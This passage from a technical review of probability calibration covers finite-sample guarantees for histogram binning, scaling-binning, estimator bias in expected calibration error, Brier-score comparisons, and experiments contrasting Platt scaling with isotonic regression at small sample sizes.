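The second step shows why the same cases can set the bin edges and supply the averages. Using data twice often causes overfitting, so earlier proofs used half the calibration set for the edges and the other half for the averages. But the edges depend only on the scores, not on the labels. Suppose 101 cases form two bins that meet at the median score. Given the median, we know that 50 cases lie below it, but not where they lie or what their labels are. We can therefore treat them as 50 new cases drawn from below the median, and setting the edge uses up only the median case instead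 of half the calibration set.

This argument doesn't apply to isotonic regression, where the labels determine the block boundaries. According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, later work has given isotonic regression a distribution-free guarantee, but only in the limit of many labels.

The original 2001 procedure includes the cases at the bin edges in the averages, which adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the bound. To break ties, Gupta and Ramdas add a tiny random number to each score, which preserves the guarantee but can put two cases with identical scores in different bins. Merging duplicate edges avoids that but produces bins whose sizes the theorem doesn't cover.

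### What the bound gives with few labels

The table gives the tolerance ε that holds in every bin with 90% confidence.

| Labels | 2 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With 100 labels and ten bins, the bound is too loose to be useful. A bin average of 0.5 could be off by 0.54, which allows any true rate from 0 to 1. With two bins the tolerance falls to 0.19, enough to show that a bin with an average of 0.8 has a true rate above one half. With 1,000 labels and five bins, each probability is within 0.11 of the true rate. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many labels. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% requires a smaller increase, since with 1,000 labels and five bins it raises the tolerance only from 0.11 to 0.13.

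These limits apply to the worst bin. The ECE, which averages over cases, is usually smaller, and Gupta and Ramdas show that its expected value is at most about √(B/2n). That bound is 0.05 for 1,000 labels and five bins, and 0.22 for 100 labels and ten bins. Neither bound includes the refinement that binning loses, so both are lowest with as few bins as possible.

The bound is weakest for rare events, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a true rate of 0.5, where labels are noisiest. If one of five bins has 199 cases and no positives, the bound permits a true rate of up to 10.8% in that bin. The third step of the proof also works with the exact binomial interval, because the labels in a bin are independent and have the same probability of being 1. The upper limit for that bin is then 2.3%. Exact intervals are therefore a better choice than the formula for events with a rate of 5% or less.

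The 2020 paper by Gupta and colleagues gives a bound that uses the observed variance of the labels in each bin. With five bins of 1,000 cases, the tolerance for a bin with an observed rate of 1% is 0.025, compared with 0.048 from Hoeffding's inequality. At an observed rate of 50%, the bound is looser than Hoeffding's, with a tolerance of 0.065. With only 200 cases per bin, the gain at 1% nearly disappears (0.097 compared with 0.108), because part of the bound depends only on the number of cases.

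### The credit-default experiment

Gupta and Ramdas compared the theory with practice on 30,000 credit-card records, with default as the outcome. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records and adjusted it by Platt scaling on another 5,000. They drew calibration sets of various sizes and test sets of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000, repeating the draw 100 times. All binning methods used ten bins. The next table shows how many labels it took to reach a tolerance of 0.1 with 90% probability.

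| Method | Type of calibration | Source of the figure | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Marginal | Experiment | 500 |
| Split-sample binning | Marginal | Experiment | 1,000 |
| Histogram binning | Marginal | 2021 bound | about 1,500 |
| Histogram binning | Conditional | 2021 bound | 2,900 |
| Split-sample binning | Marginal | 2020 bound | about 17,500 |

The marginal bound replaces log(2B/α) with log(2/α). A new case falls in only one bin, so the proof doesn't need the union bound.

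Most of the gap between 500 and 1,500 labels comes from slack in Hoeffding's inequality, and the rest from the guarantee having to hold for every distribution. With 50 labels in a bin and a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.057, and about 92% of bin averages land within 0.1 of the true rate. At a true rate of 0.5, the same precision would take nearly 70 labels per bin, or about 680 in total, so covering that case adds about 180 labels. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 labels per bin, which accounts for the other 820 or so.

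The figure of 17,500 labels is so high because the proof for split-sample binning adds a safety margin at each of several steps. It also rests on Gupta and Ramdas's optimistic assumption that a better proof could reduce one constant to 100. The published proof needs a constant of at least 2,000. At 2,000, the total would be about 175,000 labels.

Splitting the sample also makes the recalibration map less accurate. With 1,000 labels, 79% of test cases fell in bins with an error of at most 0.05 when all the labels were used both to set the bin edges and to estimate the bin values, but only 63% did when half the labels were reserved for setting the edges.

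In this experiment, isotonic regression and equal-width bins had good marginal calibration but poor conditional calibration. Both tend to put most cases in a few large groups, where the averages are accurate, and the rest in small groups, where they are not. The small groups have little effect on a marginal measure, although they often contain the highest scores.

### Dependent labels, new populations and early stopping

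The bound assumes that labels are independent. In medical imaging, a model may give a probability for every pixel of a scan. Neighbouring pixels usually have the same label, so a thousand pixels from one scan provide far less information than a thousand independent labels. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* extends the guarantee to this setting by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for dependence between pixels in an image. Dependence is also a problem when a calibration set has several records from each patient.

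Gupta and colleagues show that weighting can restore the guarantee when the new population has a different mix of cases but the same risk for each type of case. Each label's weight is the frequency of its type of case in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. If the weights range from L to U, the bound on the error grows by a factor of (U/L)². For example, if some types become twice as common and others half as common, the factor is 16. The weights must also be known or estimated well, and estimating them is hard with few cases.

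Some users would prefer to keep collecting labels until the map is accurate enough. The ordinary bound doesn't cover this, because it holds only for a calibration set whose size was fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good raises the probability of being misled by chance. Gupta and colleagues give a different bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. They describe it as only slightly looser, and it does shrink at almost the same rate, but its constants are large. For five bins with 1,000 labels each and true rates near 0.5, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.048 for a fixed sample size.

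### How scaling-binning works

Kumar and colleagues proposed scaling-binning in 2019 to reduce the number of labels that binning requires. The method divides the calibration set into three parts:

1. Fit a sigmoid or another parametric curve to the first part by minimising the squared error.
2. Apply the curve to the cases in the second part, sort them by their fitted values, and cut the list into B equal-mass bins.
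3. Apply the curve to the third part and average the fitted values in each bin. Every new case in the bin gets this average.

Histogram binning would average the labels in the third step, instead of the fitted values. In a bin of ten cases with fitted values spread evenly between 0.28 and 0.36, the average of the labels has a standard error of about 0.15, because each label is either 0 or 1. The average of the fitted values has a standard error of 0.007. The hybrid's output is less accurate than that, because the fitted curve also has error from the first step. But that error comes from estimating two parameters with all the labels in that part of the data, whereas histogram binning estimates B separate averages, each from a fraction of the labels.

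Only the first step needs labels, so the other two could use unlabelled cases. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that the cases are split among the three steps, but in their experiments they used the same cases for all three because this worked better.

"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" proves that the number of labels the scaling-binning hybrid needs to reach an error of ε grows like B + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with B/ε² for histogram binning, where B is the number of bins. With ten bins and ε = 0.05, the two expressions equal 410 and 4,000. These values are not label counts, because the theorem multiplies the expressions by a constant of unknown size. The constant depends on the data distribution, so the guarantee is not distribution-free.

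The full statement is that, with high probability,

(calibration error)² ≤ 2 × (calibration error of the best curve in the family)² + ε²,

where calibration error means the root-mean-square gap. If the best sigmoid has an error of 0.05, the limit never falls below 0.07, no matter how many labels there are.

Platt scaling alone needs only about 1/ε² labels, so the hybrid's bins don't reduce the number of labels needed. They make the calibration error measurable by limiting the hybrid to a small number of distinct outputs, each shared by many cases. Binning a curve can also lower its calibration error, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel, but it also reduces refinement.

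### Results on images and credit data

Kumar and colleagues tested the hybrid on VGG16, an older image-recognition network, with 1,000 calibration images. On CIFAR-10 they recalibrated each of the ten classes separately. With 100 bins per class, the hybrid's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. On ImageNet they recalibrated only the probability of the network's top prediction, and with 100 bins the hybrid's error was just over a fifth of histogram binning's.

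Those comparisons favor the hybrid because they spread 1,000 labels over 100 bins, leaving ten in each, while the cube-root rule suggests about ten bins. On ImageNet, histogram binning and the hybrid had similar errors with one or five bins, and the hybrid did better from ten bins upward. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated the top prediction on CIFAR-10, histogram binning did better with few bins, and the hybrid did better only with more than 30. They suggest that there was little to correct because the network was already right on 93% of images, and they advise trying both methods when the number of bins is small.

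Simulations in the same paper confirm the predicted effect of the number of bins. With a sigmoid as the true curve and 2,000 labels, going from 5 bins to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared calibration error by 3.7, while the hybrid's did not change by more than the margin of error.

In another simulation, the true rate at each score was randomly either 0.02 above or 0.02 below a sigmoid, a mild version of the jagged distributions behind the impossibility theorem. No smooth curve can follow these deviations, but they cancel within a bin. With 3,000 labels and ten bins, the hybrid's squared calibration error was about a fifth of the error from the sigmoid alone.

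In 2021, Gupta and Ramdas repeated this 2019 comparison on the credit data, using the same bins for both methods so that they differed only in what they averaged. With 1,000 labels, scaling-binning was better than histogram binning on both marginal and conditional calibration, and close to the best of all the methods. With 3,000 labels, the two were about equal for tolerances above 0.05, and with 7,000, histogram binning was better.

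In the result at 1,000 labels, the sigmoid had already been fitted to 5,000 other labelled records, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 labels are enough for the hybrid. The final step only averaged the sigmoid's outputs. In a further test, Gupta and Ramdas used 14,000 records for training, 1,000 for the sigmoid and 1,000 for the bins. The hybrid again did well, with 2,000 held-out labels in all.

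### When the sigmoid has the wrong shape

Averaging fitted values removes noise but does not correct a misspecified curve. In the earlier example of naive Bayes with a duplicated feature, a Platt curve fitted to the raw scores predicts about 0.81 for cases whose true rate is 0.95. In a bin of such cases, the fitted values also average about 0.81, even with a million labels, whereas the average of the labels would approach 0.95 as their number grows.

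Gupta and colleagues raise a more general version of this objection. The scaling-binning theorem compares the hybrid with the best curve in the family, and for some distributions even that curve is badly calibrated. The hybrid therefore has no distribution-free guarantee, although its outputs are discrete.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the hybrid's error is measurable, so a user who finds it too large can collect more labels or try another family of curves. More labels help only if the error comes from noise. If the curve has the wrong shape, the user needs a different family. Measuring the error also uses up labels, which is a drawback when there are only a few hundred.

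With few labels, a moderate misspecification may be worth accepting. The table gives each method's excess Brier score, calculated from the earlier formulas for evenly spread scores, with ten bins and a sigmoid that misses the true curve by 0.05.

| Labels | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0057 | 0.0175 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 |
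| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |

Averaging labels becomes better than averaging fitted values at about 540 labels. If the sigmoid is off by only 0.02, this takes about 3,400 labels. The hybrid's advantage over Platt scaling is that its calibration can be checked. Its Brier score is slightly worse in every row, because binning a smooth curve loses refinement.

Some later work bins after scaling but averages the labels. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues recommended ending recalibration with some form of binning, citing their guarantee for label averages. The 2021 credit experiment did this with histogram binning, applying Platt scaling first and then averaging the labels in each bin. If the sigmoid is fitted on separate data, it counts as part of the base model and the guarantee holds in full. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) also averages labels in its multiclass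 version, where the label records whether the model's top prediction was correct.

Using the average label in each bin restores the guarantee, but it also brings back the noise that the hybrid was meant to avoid. In the binary case, applying an increasing sigmoid before equal-mass binning with label averages gives exactly the same result as histogram binning on the raw scores, because the sigmoid leaves the cases in the same order and each bin therefore contains the same cases. Gupta and Ramdas report that scaling first helped in practice, but with equal-mass bins it can only help methods that use the fitted values themselves.

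The name scaling-binning is still used, for example in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025), which describes the method alongside Platt scaling and histogram binning. Anyone using a software version should check whether it averages the labels or the fitted values in each bin. With 200 labels and ten bins, each bin has 20 labels, so averaging them gives a standard error of up to 0.11. If the software averages the fitted values instead, the error depends mainly on whether a sigmoid suits the base model.

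## Measuring calibration when test cases are few

Checking whether recalibration worked also requires labels. The usual check compares the ECE before and after recalibration on a test set of labelled cases that were not used to train the base model or fit the calibration map. If the test set is small, noise in the ECE can make a good map look bad, and wide bins can hide a bad map's errors.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

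The standard way to estimate ECE is to sort the test cases into bins by score and, in each bin, find the gap between the average score and the share of positives. The estimate is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, all its scores are close to 0.5, and 100 test cases fall into ten equal-mass bins. Its true ECE is 0, but the expected estimate is about 0.12:

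1. Each bin has ten cases, so its share of positives has a standard error of 0.158, as in histogram binning.
2. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error. That gives 0.126, and the exact binomial figure is 0.123.
3. The expected gap is the same in every bin, so averaging over the bins leaves it at 0.12.

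Noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.8 × √(θ(1 − θ)B/n) for B bins, n test cases and true rates near θ. The table gives the exact values for a calibrated model with rates near 0.5.

| Test cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

When events are rare, the ECE expected from sampling noise alone is smaller in absolute terms, but it can be larger relative to the event rate. If a classifier correctly gives every case a 5% probability, its expected ECE on 100 cases in ten bins is 0.06, which is more than the event rate.

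The noise also hides improvement. If the scores are 0.05 too high in every bin, the expected estimate of calibration error with 100 cases and ten bins is 0.135. A perfect recalibration map reduces the true error by 0.05 but the expected estimate by only 0.012, to 0.123. If the scores are 0.2 too high, the expected estimate is 0.21, which is nearly right. The upward bias is therefore largest for well-calibrated models, the kind that recalibration is meant to produce.

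Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on ten image-recognition networks. They fitted curves to each network's scores and error rates and drew artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. In one simulation they made the model perfectly calibrated and drew a million test sets of 200 cases each. With 15 equal-width bins, the estimates of calibration error were consistently far above zero.

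Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, explain the bias as overfitting. They prove that computing the binned estimate is equivalent to fitting a calibration map to the test cases and measuring how far it moves the scores. The map has one line segment per bin, each parallel to the diagonal. Like any map with many parameters fitted to few labels, it also fits the noise in those labels.

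### Errors that cancel within a bin

Wide bins bias the expected calibration error (ECE) downward because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the cases in a bin have scores around 0.52 and a true rate of 0.42, while the other half have scores around 0.58 and a true rate of 0.68. Every score is wrong by about 0.1, but the average score and the average rate are both 0.55, so the bin shows no error. With a single bin for all cases, the ECE is just the absolute difference between the average score and the base rate.

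Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from noise, binning never overstates the calibration error but can greatly understate it. For any fixed set of bins and any continuous model that gives every input a different output, they construct a data distribution in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49.

"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) also tested whether binning hides calibration error in a real model. The paper applied Platt scaling to the top predictions of an ImageNet network, using 20,000 images to fit the curve, 5,000 to set the bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but it rose as bins were added. The paper concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

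A rise like this is evidence of hidden miscalibration only if noise can't explain it. With 100 bins and 25,000 cases, noise alone can give an uncorrected estimate of up to 0.03. With a few hundred test cases, adding bins wouldn't reveal the hidden errors, because the noise would be much larger than they are.

### Subtracting the noise

The upward bias is easiest to remove from the squared error. In a bin of m cases with a true gap of δ, the expected squared gap is δ² + θ(1 − θ)/m. The second term is noise, and the share of positives in the bin, ȳ, provides an estimate of it. With s̄ as the average score, the debiased estimate for the bin is

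(s̄ − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).

Dividing by m − 1 makes the correction exactly right on average. If a bin of ten cases has an average score of 0.5 and 7 positives, the squared gap is 0.040, the correction is 0.023 and the estimate is 0.017. With 5 positives, the estimate is −0.028. A calibrated model's estimates average zero, so some of them have to be negative.

Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from meteorology and proved that it needs fewer labels than the uncorrected one. To estimate a squared error of E² to within half its value, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of labels that grows like B/E², while the debiased one needs about √B/E², apart from logarithmic factors. The uncorrected estimator needs more because noise adds θ(1 − θ)/m in every bin, or θ(1 − θ)B/n overall. The correction leaves only random errors, which partly cancel across bins. For a calibrated model,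 the resulting standard deviation is about 1.4 × θ(1 − θ)√B/n.

With 100 cases, ten bins and rates near 0.5, the estimate of squared calibration error has an upward bias of 0.025. Debiasing removes this but leaves a standard deviation of 0.011, which is about the squared error of a model whose scores are wrong by 0.1. The correction also doesn't account for errors that cancel within a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed another estimator that uses equal-mass bins and keeps adding bins as long as the share of positives rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that the true rate of positives never falls as the score rises. In their simulations, it had less bias than the debiased estimator for realistically miscalibrated networks but more bias for perfectly calibrated ones. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried.

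The choice of estimator can affect which calibration map is selected. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling on each of the ten networks to find the map with the lowest error. The result from the ordinary binned ECE matched their reference answer for three networks, about as many as random choice would match. The result from their own estimator matched for seven. This comparison is rough because it covers only ten networks and the reference answers were themselves estimates from fitted curves.

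### Estimators from 2026

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without bins. Their estimator, rankECE, uses the difference between each case's label and its score:

1. Sort the test cases by score.
2. Multiply each case's difference by that of the next case.
3. Add up the products and divide by n.

Neighbouring cases have nearly the same score and independent labels, so the noise in the two differences averages out of their product, leaving the squared gap.

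The eight cases used earlier to illustrate isotonic regression can also serve as a test set, split into four bins of two. Their uncorrected squared error is 0.14, the same as if every score were wrong by 0.37. RankECE is −0.06, and its standard deviation for a calibrated model with these scores is also 0.06. The eight cases therefore provide no evidence of miscalibration, which the uncorrected error alone does not show.

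On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far short only if the gap swings up and down many times over the range of scores. Chatterjee and Barber show that for a model with scores on both sides of 0.5, every estimator of the squared error, not only rankECE, is off by at least 0.125 on average for some data distribution, however many labels it uses.

In simulations and in tests on four sentiment classifiers, rankECE was closer than the uncorrected binned estimates to the true or best available value. These comparisons averaged results over 100 test sets, so they show bias but not the noise in a single estimate. For a calibrated model with rates near 0.5, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.25/√n. With 100 cases this is 0.025, more than twice the figure for the debiased estimator with ten bins. If the true curve is smooth, a few debiased bins are probably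 the better choice for a small test set.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use cross-validation, fitting a calibration map to four fifths of the test cases and applying it to the rest. They use only the direction in which the map moves each score. If the map lowers the score, the case contributes the score minus the label, and if the map raises it, the label minus the score. For a score of 0.7 and a true rate of 0.6, a map that correctly lowers the score gives an average of 0.1, the true gap, while a map that raises it gives −0.1. The estimate can therefore be too high by chance, but not on average.

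One study compared 17 estimators by taking the predictions of 176 real classifiers and generating new labels from known calibration curves. Among the estimators fitted directly to the test cases, most overestimated the expected calibration error (ECE) in 69% to 98% of trials, while the cross-validated ones did so in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE was more accurate than the debiased estimator for squared calibration error, but for ordinary ECE it was no more accurate than binning with 15 equal-mass bins. The smallest test set had 915 cases, so the results are weak evidence about sets of 100 or 200.

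### Why binned ECE favours binned maps

Binned ECE unfairly favors histogram binning. Suppose two maps are both perfectly calibrated, with outputs near 0.5, and the test set has 200 cases. One map has five possible outputs, so its cases fill at most five bins, and noise gives it an ECE of about 0.06. The other is a smooth curve whose outputs fill 15 bins, and noise gives it an ECE of about 0.11. A constant forecast fills only one bin and would have a lower ECE than either, at 0.03.

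ECE also doesn't measure refinement, so it doesn't penalize a map for merging scores that had different event rates. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues report a 15-bin ECE but don't use it to rank methods, because binned maps did well on it while making the predictions worse overall.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin, which biases ECE the other way, in favour of smooth maps. Gupta and Ramdas point out that a continuous map has to be binned before its ECE can be measured, which may hide some of its error, while a map with a few fixed outputs can be measured as it is. The two biases won't generally offset each other, so an ECE comparison of binned and smooth maps is hard to interpret, whichever scores better.

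### Comparing scores before and after

The change in Brier score avoids these problems because it needs no bins and no estimate of the true curve. For cases with score s, true rate θ and corrected probability g, the expected fall in the Brier score is

(s − θ)² − (g − θ)².

The unavoidable part of the penalty, θ(1 − θ), is the same before and after recalibration, so it cancels when the two expected scores are compared. Kängsepp and colleagues prove the corresponding result for log loss and other scores of the same type. A fall in the expected score therefore means the map has moved the probabilities closer to the truth. The fall can't come from better refinement, and any refinement lost by merging the classifier's scores raises the expected score.

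In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove that the best possible recalibration map lowers the expected score by exactly the base model's calibration error. The expected gain from any other map is therefore a lower bound on that error. If the gain is near zero, the base model may already be well calibrated or the map may be poor. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that the gain is useful in either case, because it is the improvement a user would get from adding that map.

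For a small sample, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Fit the map on the calibration set and apply it to fresh test cases. If there are too few labels for two sets, use cross-validation: divide the cases into five parts and correct each part with a map fitted on the other four.
2. For each case, subtract the squared error of the corrected probability from that of the original score.
3. Report the mean of these differences with its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √n.

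Comparing the original and recalibrated scores case by case removes most of the noise, because a surprising outcome raises the penalty for both. Suppose the original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and recalibration moves each by 0.045. With 200 cases, the standard error of the mean difference in penalty is about 0.003. It would be about 0.02 if the two versions were tested on separate sets of 200 cases.

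The standard error is only approximate with cross-validation, because the five maps share most of their data. The same procedure works for log loss if neither version gives probabilities of 0 or 1.

A recalibration map should be scored on cases that were not used to fit it. Histogram binning has an ECE of exactly 0 on its own calibration cases when ECE is measured with the same bins, because each output is the average label in its bin. The Brier score on those cases is misleading too. With 200 cases, ten bins and true rates near 0.5, histogram binning appears to improve an already calibrated model's Brier score by about 0.0125 on the calibration cases, but worsens it by the same amount on new cases. For Platt scaling on logits, the false gain is about 0.0025.

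### What 200 test cases can show

Suppose the base model gives a score of 0.545 to cases with a true rate of 0.5, and the map corrects this exactly. The correction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.045², or about 0.002. On a single case, the squared error falls by 0.047 (from 0.297 to 0.250) if the event doesn't happen and rises by 0.043 (from 0.207 to 0.250) if it does.

A test set of 200 cases with exactly 100 events would show the true gain of 0.002. But the number of events has a standard deviation of 7, and with 105 or more events the map appears to do harm, even though it is perfect. This happens in about one test set in four.

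The differences have a standard deviation of 0.045, so the standard error of their mean is 0.045/√200 = 0.0032. Even if the observed gain is exactly 0.002, its 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.008, a range that includes both slight harm from the map and a gain four times as large as the one observed.

The next table gives the results of the same calculation for other amounts of miscalibration, again assuming true rates near 0.5 and a map that removes the whole error. A test detects the gain if the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero.

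| Error in the scores | Gain in Brier score | Chance that 200 cases show the gain | Cases needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 29% | 780 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 11% | 3,100 |
| 0.045 | 0.0020 | 9% | 3,900 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 5% | 19,600 |

Tests based on ECE have similar limits. In simulations with evenly spread scores, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10.

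Testing a recalibration map can therefore take far more labels than fitting it. When a model's scores are off by 0.05, Platt scaling starts to improve them at about 200 labels, according to the earlier break-even formula, but reliably testing even a perfect correction takes about 3,100.

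## Experiments comparing parametric and nonparametric maps

A few hundred test cases are rarely enough to show which of two calibration maps is better, so researchers average over many datasets, base models and random splits. In most of these experiments, a parametric map does better than isotonic regression when labels are few. The results differ on how many labels isotonic regression needs to match it, and on whether a good base model should be recalibrated.

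### Learning curves

In the best-known comparison, published in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained ten kinds of model on 4,000 cases from each of eight binary problems, in which between 3% and 53% of cases were positive. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases, with ten trials per problem. They reported the squared error, averaged over the eight problems, for every kind of model except single decision trees.

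With small calibration sets, Platt scaling had the lower error for all nine kinds of model. Isotonic regression caught up between 200 and 1,000 labels, depending on the model, and from 1,000 labels onwards it was always at least as good. The earlier formulas predict a crossover in this range if the sigmoid differs from the true curve by 0.04 to 0.06.

The base model mattered as much as the map:

| Base models | Small calibration sets | Large calibration sets |
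|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, boosted stumps, SVMs | Recalibration helps, Platt scaling more | Both maps help about equally |
| Naive Bayes | Recalibration helps at almost every size | Isotonic regression helps more |
| Random forests, nearest neighbours | Too few labels to help | Recalibration helps |
| Neural networks, bagged trees, logistic regression | Recalibration does harm | Neither map helps much |

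The common rule of thumb of 1,000 labels depends on how the experiment was set up. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana put each model's output straight into the sigmoid. For a model that outputs probabilities, this is the raw version of Platt scaling, which can't leave correct probabilities unchanged. They noticed that the fitted sigmoids pulled the neural networks' well-calibrated probabilities away from 0 and 1. A sigmoid fitted to logits can leave correct probabilities unchanged, so isotonic regression would probably need more labels to catch up with it.

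The averages also don't show how the problems differed. In a problem with only 3% positive cases, a calibration set of 32 cases contains about one positive on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none.

Recent experiments that vary the size of the calibration set are much smaller. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one with 50, 100, 200 and 295 labels. Its maps correct automatic ratings of art critiques rather than probabilities, but the trade-off is the same. The sigmoid had the lower average error with 50 and 295 labels, and isotonic regression with 100 and 200, but the two never differed by more than 0.005 on an error of about 0.45. Over 30 random draws of the labels, however, the error of isotonic regression varied 1.6 times as much as the sigmoid's with 50 labels, and 2.7 times as much with 200. Someone with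 a single calibration set gets only one such draw, so the more stable map is the safer choice when the average errors are this close.

Even 50 labels can greatly improve the calibration of a language model's confidence. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) had five models solve arithmetic word problems from three datasets. One measure of confidence was the average probability the model gave to the words and digits of its final answer. On the hardest dataset, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time but had an average confidence of about 97%, an ECE of 0.62. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.06, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.09.

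Correcting an error that large hardly requires fitting a curve. A constant forecast, set to the share of right answers among 50 labelled ones, would typically be off by only about 0.05. The result therefore shows that 50 labels can correct a badly wrong average, but it doesn't show that they can determine the shape of a calibration map.

Ma and colleagues also found that isotonic regression often had a lower ECE than Platt scaling, which seems to contradict the 2005 result. For the answer-based confidence, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was compared with temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. They fitted a two-parameter Platt curve to a different measure, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. In that comparison, isotonic regression had a lower ECE in six combinations, a higher ECE in eight and the same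 ECE in one. Binned ECE also tends to favour step-shaped maps, so even the six lower scores may overstate the advantage of isotonic regression.

In the same study, recalibration needed fewer labels on the hardest dataset than on the two easier ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 82% of the easier questions correctly, so a set of 50 contains about nine wrong answers. A set of 50 from the hardest dataset contains about 32. Ma and colleagues explain that small samples of easy questions contain too few confident mistakes to reveal the model's overconfidence.

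Aavola's (2025) master's thesis, *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, covers the case where labels are plentiful. Aavola drew 10,000 labels from each of five known calibration curves, fitted five maps, and repeated this 100 times. For isotonic regression, the average error stayed within about 0.03 at every score. The average error reached about 0.17 for a histogram with 15 equal-width bins, 0.20 for beta calibration and 0.22 for a sigmoid. The sigmoid hardly changed from one set of labels to the next, so nearly all its error was bias. Some of the true curves had plateaus or irregular steps, which no smooth curve with two or three parameters can follow.

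Two details make the comparison less clear. One of the true curves was very nearly s³/(s³ + (1 − s)³), which multiplies the logit of the score s by three. Beta calibration matched it almost perfectly, while the sigmoid, fitted to the raw score, had small but systematic errors. A sigmoid fitted to the logit would also have matched it. Another true curve was a steep sigmoid in the raw score, which Platt scaling should have fitted closely. The thesis reports large errors there, so a problem with the fitting may have inflated the errors reported for the sigmoid.

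### Results with about 100 labels

Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, tested recalibration with calibration sets of the sizes for which the 2005 curves favour Platt scaling. This study is also old now, but few later ones have looked so closely at calibration sets this small. It used six public datasets of 714 to 1,536 cases. Holding out a tenth of the training data gave 64 to 138 calibration cases.

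Their main map was an ensemble that averages several near-isotonic regressions. Each works like isotonic regression, except that the probability may fall slightly as the score rises, at a penalty. They tried Platt scaling only on SVMs.

They began with simulated data, for which they could calculate each case's true probability. There were 100 cases in each class, so a held-out tenth of the training data was only about 18 cases. The table gives the mean squared distance from the true probabilities, and its last column is for a remedy described below.

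| Classifier | No recalibration | Near-isotonic, held-out cases | Near-isotonic, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.072 |
| SVM | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Random forest | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| Neural network | 0.047 | 0.106 | 0.039 |

Fitting the near-isotonic map to held-out cases made all four classifiers worse. Platt scaling harmed the SVM less, but still raised its error from 0.039 to 0.074. Theory predicts a rise of about this size, because the variance of a two-parameter curve fitted to 18 labels is up to 0.028.

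The real datasets gave similar results. The held-out near-isotonic map raised the log loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of four classifiers and six datasets. The exception was naive Bayes on a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, where the original probabilities were very poor. The next table shows the change in the SVM's log loss.

| Dataset | Calibration cases | Platt scaling | Near-isotonic, held-out cases | Near-isotonic, generated data |
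|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 64 | +3% | +144% | +1% |
| Blood donation | 67 | +8% | +227% | −2% |
| Mammography | 74 | +2% | +133% | +1% |
| Biodegradation | 94 | +4% | +172% | −0.4% |
| Contraceptive use | 132 | +1% | +67% | −1% |
| Letters O and Q | 138 | +67% | +669% | −10% |

Platt scaling improved none of the six, but it did little harm on five. The percentages for the letters are large because the SVM hardly ever confused the two letters, so the starting loss was very small.

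Platt scaling may have failed to improve the SVM's probabilities because they had already been Platt scaled. The software that Alasalmi and colleagues used can turn an SVM's scores into probabilities with a Platt curve fitted by cross-validation on the whole training set. If it produced the "uncalibrated" probabilities this way, which seems likely, the experiment compared a Platt curve based on all the training labels with a second one based on a tenth of them.

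Most of the harm from the near-isotonic map came from confident predictions that were wrong. On the biodegradation data, the map raised the SVM's log loss by 172% but its squared error only from 0.101 to 0.113. For naive Bayes on the letters data, log loss rose while squared error fell from 0.135 to 0.109.

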